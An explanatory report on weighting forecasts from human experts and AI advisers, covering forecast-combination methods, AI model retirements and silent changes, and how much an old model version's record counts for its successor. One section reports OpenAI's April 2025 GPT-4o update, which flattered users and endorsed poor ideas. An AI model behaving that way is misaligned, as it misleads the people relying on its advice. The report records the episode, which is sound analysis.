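Risk analysts often have to combine experts who have answered only a dozen questions, far too few to estimate correlations. Many of them use the Classical Model, a method developed by Roger Cooke that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, describe the procedure:

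1. The analysts write *calibration questions*, usually 10 to 15, from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analysts have them or will get them.
2. For each of these questions, and for the questions that the decision maker cares about, every expert gives three values. The expert thinks that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
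3. The analysts score each expert's *statistical accuracy*, which is the probability of seeing results at least this far from the stated percentages if those percentages were right. The range from lowest to highest value should miss the truth about once in ten questions. An expert whose ranges miss five times in ten gets a very low score, since the chance of so many misses is about 0.0016.
4. They also score *information*, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
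5. They multiply the two scores and weight the experts in proportion to the result, giving zero to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that gives the blend the best score, and then average the experts' probability distributions with these weights.

Multiplying the scores stops experts from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they are accurate but useless. But statistical accuracy affects the weights far more than information does, because it can differ ten-thousandfold within a panel of five experts, while information differs much less. The method often comes close to relying on a single expert. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies and found that in 12 of them the weighted blend had the same scores as the best single expert.

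These studies took place between 2006 and 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on the product of the two scores. When they set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies.

Robert Clemen had objected to this kind of test in 2008. Weights fitted to a set of questions tend to look good on those questions, but a decision maker needs them to work on new ones. Clemen proposed leaving out one calibration question at a time, setting the weights from the others and scoring the blend on the omitted question. In a preliminary look at 14 studies, performance weights did better in 9, which was not statistically significant.

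Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and each is weighted by how well they fit the tosses so far. After ten tosses with five heads, they get equal weight and the blend says 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the second, so the blend gives heads 68% and the omitted tail only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so every omitted toss looks badly predicted. The bias is real, but the example also shows that the weights can overreact to chance. After nine tosses, they would have given one expert at least four times the weight of the other because of chance alone.

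Colson and Cooke tried a test that left out more questions at a time. They set the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions, scored the blends on the other 20%, and averaged over all the ways of splitting the questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. In a typical study, they scored 1.4 times as high as equal weights on the omitted questions, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that had set the weights.

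Performance weights won because their ranges were narrower. On the omitted questions, they had about twice the information of equal weights but only about three quarters of the statistical accuracy score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small beside the enormous differences between individual experts. A berth planner might accept it to get a narrower forecast, but someone who has to keep tugs ready for a gas tanker might prefer the wider range. The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies, 33, suggests, because each test in a study with ten calibration questions used only two of them.

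Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to forecasts that 58 experts in eight groups made about the Great Barrier Reef. They found that performance weights could improve on equal weights, but that nobody could be sure of this in advance.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have had similar disappointments with the formula for optimal weights, which often does worse than a simple average. This result is so common that it has a name, the *forecast combination puzzle*. It is puzzling because equal weights are one of the formula's possible solutions, so in theory the formula should never do worse than the simple average.

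The usual explanation is estimation error. The formula gives the best weights when the variances and correlations are known, but forecasters have to estimate them from a limited record. An adviser that has been lucky then gets too much weight. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, showed that estimating the weights increases the variance of the blend and can bias it even when every forecast in it is unbiased. The "optimal" blend can then do worse than equal weights, or even than the individual forecasts in it.

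Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, worked out when estimated weights are worth having. With m advisers and T resolved questions, and under conditions favourable to estimation, the weights beat a simple average only if

gain from the true best weights > (m − 1) / T

where the gain is the percentage by which equal weights increase the mean squared error. Suppose the port's advisers miss by 3 and 4 hours and their errors are unrelated. Equal weights increase the mean squared error by 8.5%, so the port needs about 12 ships before estimating weights pays off. If the second adviser misses by only 3.3 hours and the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 1.2% and the port needs more than 80 ships. With ten advisers, the cost of estimation would be nine times as high.

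Elliott and Liao also tested weights on forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had predicted growth for more than 40 of the same quarters. When they estimated weights from part of the record and tested them on the rest, the simple average did better than the weighted average in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar accuracy and made similar errors, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently.

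The port can still leave some advisers out of the average. Elliott and Liao showed that, when unequal weights would help most, it is best to drop some forecasters and average the others. The Good Judgment Project did something close to this when it put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. The 15 models that voted on Colombian law probably included several that a sensible buyer would have dropped.

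When records are short, Wang and colleagues recommend either equal weights or weights that ignore correlations, such as weighting each adviser by one divided by its mean squared error. Ignoring correlations is risky for AI advisers because three products built on the same model would count as three separate advisers. The port could avoid this, without estimating correlations precisely, by averaging the advisers it knows or suspects to be near copies and treating the average as one adviser.

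### Weights that change after every question

All of these methods set the weights once, from a fixed record. The port could instead adjust them every time a ship arrives. In the *multiplicative-weights* method, all advisers start with equal weight, and after each question the port calculates

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

and divides by the total so that the weights again add up to one. The loss measures how badly the adviser did on that question, from 0 for a right answer to 1 for a wrong one. The learning rate η sets how sharply the port reacts. If η is 0.69, each wrong answer halves an adviser's weight relative to one that was right.

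The method guarantees a limit on *regret*, the difference between the port's total loss and that of the best single adviser, which the port can identify only afterwards. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) gives a limit proportional to √(T ln K) for T questions and K advisers. A standard version of the bound, for a well-chosen η, is √(T ln K / 2). With two advisers and 300 questions this is about 10, so the port would give at most about ten more wrong answers than the better adviser. The regret per question shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The proof does not require independent errors or stable accuracy, and the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

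A stronger result holds for advisers that state probabilities. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the port uses this loss and sets η to 1, the update becomes Bayes' rule and the regret can never exceed ln K. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) explains that this is because the blend gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/K of the probability that the best adviser gave it, and taking logarithms turns that factor into ln K. For two advisers the limit is about 0.69, however many questions the port asks.

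Matching the best single adviser is a low standard if the best adviser changes. Suppose adviser A has made 20 mistakes in 200 questions and adviser B has made 40. A then gets worse and is wrong 40% of the time, while B stays at 20%. A's lead of 20 mistakes shrinks by one every five questions on average, so their weights become equal only after about 100 more questions. Choosing a different η doesn't change this, because the weights are equal only when the two totals are equal. If A had built its lead at the same rate over 2,000 questions, the port would need about 1,000 more.

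The guarantee still holds over those 100 questions. A and B each make 60 mistakes, and the port does not do much worse. But someone who switched from A to B at the right moment would make only 40.

### Forgetting old results

The simplest remedy is to give old results less weight. With *exponential discounting*, the port multiplies the weight of every past result by a constant factor each time a new one comes in. If the factor is 0.98, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.98, and the one before that 0.98² ≈ 0.96. A result from 34 questions ago has a weight of about 0.5, and one from 200 questions ago less than 0.02. On a long record the weights add up to about 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, so forecasters might call this an effective sample of about 50.

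(The random error is smaller than that figure suggests. A discounted average with a factor of 0.98 has the same standard error as a plain average of the last 99 results, because the older results still help a little.)

Discounting helps the port notice A's decline sooner. A's discounted accuracy starts near 90% and, k questions after the decline, averages 60% + 30% × 0.98^k. It falls below B's 80% after about 20 questions, instead of 100 without discounting. With a lower discount factor, the port would notice even sooner, but the ranking of A and B would depend more on luck. The table shows this trade-off for long records, assuming A and B make unrelated errors.

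| Discount factor | Total weight of past results | Questions until A ranks below B after its decline | Chance that A ranks below B before its decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 40 | 0.2% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4 | 19% |

With a factor of 0.90, the port would react to a real decline within a few ships, but it would also rank the better adviser second about a fifth of the time when nothing had changed. No factor avoids both slow reactions and mistaken rankings. A port that used only the most recent results, say the last 50 ships, would face the same trade-off when deciding how many to keep. According to Wang and colleagues, both methods suit relationships that change over time and work quite poorly when the relationships are stable.

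The best discount factor also depends on how often the port asks questions. With a discount of 0.98 per question, old results count for a few months at a port with one ship a day, but for only about a week at a port with ten. Answers about ships on the same day tend to share errors, so the busier port would do better to discount by the day.

### Fixed Share

Discounting shortens the memory of every adviser's record. *Fixed Share*, an algorithm that Herbster and Warmuth introduced in the 1990s, keeps the multiplicative update but stops any adviser's weight from falling so low that it cannot recover. After each update, every adviser gives up a fraction α of its weight, which the others divide equally. If v is an adviser's weight after the multiplicative update and there are K advisers, its new weight is

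(1 − α)v + α(1 − v) / (K − 1)

This example exaggerates the problem to make the arithmetic easy. Each mistake halves an adviser's weight relative to the other's, and α is 0.05. Adviser A is right and B is wrong 20 times in a row, and after that B is right and A is wrong.

| | A's weight, multiplicative update only | A's weight, Fixed Share |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After 20 right answers | 0.999999 | 0.905 |
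| After 1 mistake | 0.999998 | 0.794 |
| After 2 mistakes | 0.999996 | 0.643 |
| After 3 mistakes | 0.999992 | 0.476 |

Under Fixed Share, A loses its majority after three mistakes. With the multiplicative update alone, A would have to make 20 mistakes before the two advisers had equal weight. The drawback of the faster recovery is that, while A was answering every question correctly, the port still gave almost a tenth of the weight to an adviser that was always wrong.

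Fixed Share has a guarantee that allows for change. It compares the port with someone who divides the questions into S stretches after seeing all the results and uses the best adviser for each stretch. For losses between 0 and 1, Lu and Zhang give a bound on the regret proportional to √(ST ln(KT/S)), if the port sets η and α well. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, give an exact bound for log loss:

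regret ≤ S ln K + (S − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − S) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the cost of not knowing which adviser is best in each stretch. The other two are the cost of not knowing when to switch. (In their version, an adviser also gets back a small part of the weight it gives up, which hardly matters.)

The proof resembles the one for Bayes' rule. Fixed Share behaves like a forecaster who thinks that, before each new question, there is a probability α that the best adviser will be redrawn at random from all K. The best sequence of advisers in hindsight has S − 1 switches and T − S points where the adviser stays the same, so this forecaster gave it a probability of at least α^(S−1) × (1 − α)^(T−S) × (1/K)^S. The blend therefore gave the outcomes at least that fraction of the probability that the best sequence gave them. Taking logarithms produces the three terms.

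For two advisers, 300 questions and one switch, the bound is 8.1 if α is 1/299, the actual rate of switching, and 19.7 if α is 0.05. Giving every outcome a 50% chance would lead to a total log loss of 208, so even the larger bound is a useful guarantee for the port. But assuming too much change also weakens the guarantee.

### What the guarantees do not promise

Regret is measured only against the advisers the port has. If all of them miss the same fog, the port will miss it too, and its regret will be zero. If the port gives equal starting weights to five versions of one model and a single rival, five sixths of the weight will be on the same opinion. The port should therefore count the five versions as one adviser and split that adviser's starting weight among them.

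The bounds also apply to the total loss over many questions and give very little information about the next one. They are especially weak when a few mistakes cost far more than the rest. The multiplicative-weights bound for 300 questions was about ten times the largest possible loss. If that loss is the €500,000 that a serious error about a gas tanker might cost, the bound guarantees only that the port's regret will stay below about €5 million. The advisers would save the port €150,000 over the same period, at €500 per ship.

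To update the weights, the port needs to know how every adviser would have done on every question. It must keep asking an adviser whose answers it has almost stopped using, or it will never find out that the adviser has improved. It also has to wait for the outcomes. If it asks about 30 ships before the first arrives, neither discounting nor Fixed Share can respond to a decline that began with the first ship until the port has asked about all 30. The regret bounds hold even for advisers that misreport to gain weight, but the best of several misleading advisers may still be a poor one.

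The port also has to choose α or a discount factor without knowing how often its advisers will change, since one or two past changes are not enough to estimate a rate. But if a developer announces when it will replace a model, the port can move weight away from that adviser on that date, before the new version has made any mistakes.

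## How often do AI models change, and what are their users told?

Developers announce most model replacements in advance, and notice ranges from six months to none. They announce some other changes late or not at all, and these can alter the port's adviser without changing its name.

### Snapshots and aliases

A company that builds on a language model usually reaches it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request specifies either a *snapshot*, a fixed and dated version such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, or an *alias*, a general name such as `gpt-5` that the developer can point to a new version. If the port's software uses a snapshot, its next 200 answers should come from the same model as its last 200, whereas the developer can change the model behind an alias.

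Some aliases are meant to be redirected to newer models. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google Cloud describes an "auto-updated" alias that switches to each new stable version when it comes out. A port that uses such an alias gets each improvement without any work, but the alias's track record then combines results from several models.

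An alias may stop working at the same time as the dated version it points to. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after the dated version shut down. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on the same day.

Even a specific model name can become an alias for another model. When Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google had told existing users of its Gemini 2.5 models that they were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later it announced that, from 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a silent reroute is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown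 produces an error that somebody has to fix, while rerouted requests mostly keep returning answers. After a reroute, the port would keep filing the new model's answers under the old model's name.

### Deprecation and retirement

*Deprecation* is the developer's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and *retirement* is the date the model stops being available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a deprecated model as one that still works but that the company no longer recommends, and states that requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown".

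Companies don't all use the words this way. When GitHub (2026) wrote that it had "deprecated" Claude Opus 4.5 and five other models in its programming assistant, Copilot, it meant that most users could no longer select them. Anyone who reads that a supplier has deprecated a model should look for the date it stops working.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI does not give a reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

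At five ships a day, sixty days' notice would let the port test the replacement on about 300 ships. By the earlier calculation for comparing advisers on different ships, that is enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, but not from 90% to 85%.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. OpenAI announced GPT-5's shutdown in June 2026, and a list reproduced in a reply in *Clarification needed* gives GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol, which it had released only on 29 September, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays supported. A customer who had tested GPT-5.5 over the summer could still move to it, but it would probably be retired sooner than GPT-6.1 Sol.

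Announced dates can also change. An OpenAI e-mail reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice* gave July 2026 as the shutdown date for one of its speech models, but OpenAI later listed the same model for shutdown in January 2027. OpenAI had also said that customers could create new fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further on a customer's own examples, until 6 January 2027. According to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), it moved that cutoff earlier, to 15 December 2026. A fine-tuned model shuts down with the model it came from, so a port that had trained GPT-4o on its own shipping records would lose that version when GPT-4o shut down.

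The developer's retirement date for a model may not be the one that matters to the port. Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they operate, and Copilot dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 three months before Anthropic retired it. Dates can also differ between one company's products, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but remained in the API, where OpenAI plans to keep it until April 2027. If the port buys its adviser from a software vendor, it needs to know which model the vendor uses, through which service, and whether the vendor will pass on retirement notices.

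### How long models last

The table gives the lifetimes of ten models that their developers withdrew, or planned to withdraw, between August 2026 and January 2027. Most dates come from the developers. A Japanese list of shutdowns, oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, gives the notice date for Claude Opus 4.5, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* gives the dates for Gemini 4 Argon's withdrawal. For Google's models, the last date is the day requests start going to another model.

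| Model | Released | Deprecation announced | Retired or rerouted | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months |
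| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |

(The date in a snapshot's name is not always its release date. Claude Opus 4.5's name carries 1 November 2025, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives 24 November as the day it came out.)

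The table makes lifetimes look as if they are shrinking faster than they are. It includes a model released in August 2026 only if that model was short-lived, because longer-lived models from the same period are still running. Anthropic's largest models give a fairer comparison. Going by the dates in their names, Claude Opus 3 lasted about 22 months and Opus 4 about 13. Lifetimes therefore dropped with the fourth generation, and they have stayed between 12 and 14 months since. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. For Opus 4.5, that date was exactly a year after release, and Anthropic retired the model two months later.

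These lifetimes are short compared with the track records some decisions need. The port wanted about 3,000 answers without a serious error before it would rely on the adviser's answers about gas tankers without checking them. At five ships a day, that takes 600 days. GPT-5 and the Claude models in the table did not last that long. A port that adopted o3 on the day of its release would have finished the test four days before its shutdown. Gemini 3.7 Flash would have lasted only about 280 ships.

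Customers who always want the newest model switch more often than model retirements require. Google released three versions of Gemini Flash between 21 July and 2 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list new versions of its Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable models between 22 September and 9 November. A port that upgraded each time would rarely have more than a few hundred resolved questions for the model it was using.

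### What can change under an unchanged name

A snapshot fixes the model's *weights*, the numbers that it learned in training. The answers also depend on the software and instructions around the weights, and a developer can change those without changing the name:

- **Weights.** These can change whenever the customer uses an alias or a chat application instead of a snapshot.
- **System prompt.** This is a set of standing instructions that a developer adds before the user's question, for example about tone or about when to decline.
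- **Tools.** The model may search the web, open pages or run calculations, and the rules for doing so change.
- **Routing.** A product with one name may pass easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.
- **Serving software.** This runs the weights on particular chips and turns the model's output probabilities into words.

A seemingly minor change to a tool can affect an adviser even when its model stays the same. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic restricted the page-opening tool in its managed agents to web addresses that had already appeared in the session. The change makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into leaking data. Addresses in the agent's system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, do not count. Suppose the port had put the address of its tide tables there. Its adviser would no longer have been able to open them, and might well have kept making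 predictions without them.

In November Anthropic also began adding a watermark to text generated by three existing models. The release note does not mention any effect on accuracy, and there may be none, but a port that watched only for new model names would not have known to check.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, an automatic switch chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the switch had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. Results from any tests run during that time therefore partly reflected the fault.

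### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's view, this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the version anyway. The company did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to tell users about such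 updates in future, whether or not they were subtle.

A port could easily miss a change like this in its own record. If the planners only asked "Will this ship berth late?", a more flattering adviser might be as accurate as before. It would do worse when a planner wrote "I think this one will be on time, do you agree?" The port could see the difference only if its record included how the planners phrased each question. Dated snapshots of GPT-4o in the API were safer here because the update went to ChatGPT.

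### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three separate errors in its serving systems that had degraded some of Claude's answers over several weeks. The weights had not changed, so using a fixed snapshot of the model would not have protected customers.

One error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second error occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. The third involved a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips, and could make the system exclude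 the most probable next word.

Anthropic took weeks to diagnose these errors. Its regular tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three errors also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked inconsistent.

A track record is a poor way to detect such faults. Suppose the port's adviser is normally right 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall accuracy falls to 89.8%, and no port has enough ships to notice. If 16% do, it falls to 85.2%, but a port would need several hundred ships to detect the drop, and by then the worst hour would be long past. The average also obscures differences between users. A user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again for follow-up questions,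 so one port might have received poor advice for a fortnight while its neighbour noticed nothing.

### An early study of drift

Unannounced changes to AI models became a prominent worry in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. In the most widely quoted test, which asked whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

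In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime" would therefore fall from 100% to zero. They argued that the result mostly reflected a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test. Accuracy still fell sharply, from 84% to 51%, but to about the score from always giving the same answer rather than to almost nothing. They also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This was largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code.

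The study is now out of date and doesn't show how current models change, but its distinction between ability and behaviour still matters to users. If the port's software accepts only "yes" or "no" and a new version of the adviser writes "Yes, probably", the software may record an error even though the adviser's ability to answer questions about ships hasn't changed.

### Losing a model overnight

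A developer can also remove a model that people are relying on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. After protests, it restored access for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that some of them had needed more time to move their work and that they preferred GPT-4o's manner. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. The API version stayed available throughout, so a port that used the model through its own software would have kept access.

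Governments can also interrupt access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). No developer's notice period covers an order of this kind. For those 19 days, the port would have had to use another adviser for about 95 ships, and it might not have been keeping a record of that adviser's performance.

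### What preserved weights allow

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that researchers meanwhile lose access to models they were studying or comparing. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models.

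Anthropic could test a preserved model again, but preservation alone does not let anyone outside the company do so. Suppose the port discovers in March that its new adviser is poor at predicting delays from ice. The port would like to know whether the old adviser was any better, but that model was retired in January and the port never asked it about ice. Anthropic could in principle ask the stored model now, but the port has only the answers it collected earlier.

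Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts, but these interviews don't replace a record of a model's accuracy. Anthropic reports that in a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 mostly expressed preferences about the process and about support for its users.

A faithful re-test would need the old system prompt, tools and serving software, and the information available on the day, as well as the weights. For its part, the port can save every question exactly as asked, the documents that went with it, the settings, the date and the full answer. It should keep these records on its own systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation dashboard and its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their evidence there had to move it.

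The port could keep access to an old model in two ways. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity, through its sales team, that continues after a model's shutdown date. Or the port could run its own copy of a model whose developer publishes the weights for download, for as long as it has suitable hardware. It could then ask both the old and new versions about this winter's ships, which it can't do with a retired model that only the developer holds.

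## How much of an old version's record belongs to the new version?

Suppose the developer retires the model behind the port's adviser and the port moves to its successor. The old version was right for 180 of 200 ships. After six days, the new one has been right for 24 of 30. The planners have to decide whether the 200 old answers count towards their estimate of the new version's accuracy.

They could apply the old version's whole record to the new one, which happens by default when the port's software files answers under a product name. Or they could judge the new version only on its own 30 answers. This wastes information if the two versions have much in common, as successive models from one developer often do.

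### Counting old answers at a discount

Statisticians face the same choice when they have results from an earlier clinical trial and only a few patients in the current one. A standard compromise is the *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It counts each old result as a fraction *a* of a new one. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, a value of 0 discards the old data and a value of 1 weights old and new equally. (The name comes from the mathematics, which raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *a*.)

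The port can start from a *uniform prior*, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any answers come in. This has the same effect as starting the count with one right answer and one wrong one. The estimated accuracy of the new version is then

(1 + 180a + 24) / (2 + 200a + 30)

| Value of each old answer | New answers the old record is worth | Estimated accuracy | 95% range |
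|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full inheritance) | 200 | 88% | 84% to 92% |
| 1/5 | 40 | 85% | 76% to 92% |
| 0 (start from zero) | 0 | 78% | 63% to 90% |

The new version's results don't show which row is right. An adviser that is right 90% of the time in the long run would get 24 or fewer right out of 30 about 7% of the time, so the new version may be as good as the old one and have scored lower by chance.

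### What should set the discount?

Ibrahim and Chen meant the discount to measure how much the old and new data differ, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026). For the port, that means how far an update usually moves the adviser's accuracy. Let t be the typical size of the change (its standard deviation), and assume that updates lower accuracy as often as they raise it. The old record can then be wrong about the new version because of luck in the n old results, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, or because of the update, which adds t². Comparing the total with the variance of a single new answer gives

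a = 1 / (1 + nt² / (p(1 − p)))

With 200 old answers and p at 90%, a is 0.82 if updates typically change accuracy by 1 percentage point, 0.22 if they change it by 4, and 0.04 if they change it by 10. A port that counts each old answer as one fifth of a new one therefore assumes that updates typically change accuracy by about 4 points.

The formula also limits how much a long record can be worth. With typical changes of 4 points, the 200 old answers are worth 44 new ones, but 2,000 would be worth only 55, and no record could be worth more than 56. Counting each old answer as a fixed one fifth of a new one would have made those 2,000 worth 400. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which used a power prior to combine two trials, gives two reasons for discounting old data. A very large old data set can otherwise overwhelm a small new one, and researchers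 may have gathered the two sets differently, as the port would have if it had rewritten its standard instructions between versions.

The data can be used to set how much weight the old record gets, but the usual method behaves oddly as data accumulate. In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen (2023) proved that, for a common family of models, the weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and does not settle on 1 even if they match perfectly. With 30 new ships, the port has far too little data for either result to matter much, and its choice of weight will mostly reflect judgement.

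The port can at least check whether the choice of *a* matters by trying several values, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests. If the planners need an adviser that is right at least 75% of the time, all three estimates in the table pass. If they need 80%, the decision depends on the discount, and collecting more answers would be wiser than arguing about *a*.

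The old version's record can be discounted by different amounts for different purposes. Suppose the old version made no serious errors in 200 answers and the new one has made none in 30. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the new version's rate of serious errors is 1.3% if the old answers count in full, about 4% if they count one fifth, and 10% if they count for nothing. An update can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while introducing a kind of mistake that the old version never made, so there is a good case for ignoring the old answers when estimating the rate of serious errors.

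### A better average can hide new errors

The port saved its 200 old questions, so it can ask the new version the same ones. Suppose the new version gets 186 right, while the old version got 180.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 170 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 4 |

The update repaired 16 answers and broke 10. As evidence of improvement this is weak. If the versions were equally good, each of the 26 ships on which they differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would happen about 33% of the time. (This calculation is a paired sign test.)

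The ten *new errors*, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, may matter more to the port than the gain of six. The old version was right about 96% of container ships but only 72% of bulk carriers. Suppose the planners had noticed this, and so checked every answer about a bulk carrier and accepted every answer about a container ship. They caught the 14 bulk-carrier errors, and only the 6 container-ship errors got into the berth plan. Now suppose the update repairs all 14 bulk-carrier errors and 2 of the container-ship errors, but its 10 new errors all concern container ships. The adviser now makes 14 errors instead of 20, but if the planners keep checking the same way, all 14 get into the berth plan, up from 6, while the planners spend their time checking answers that are now always right.

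In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring this problem with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the port, the score is 170/180, or 94%. An update with no new errors scores 100%.

The researchers also tested the effect on people with an online game. Workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could instead pass up the reward and have the game compute the right answer. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16, so workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy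 to 85%. Teams did better when the update added no new errors. When it added some, they did worse than teams whose AI had stayed at 80%, because people had to relearn when to trust it.

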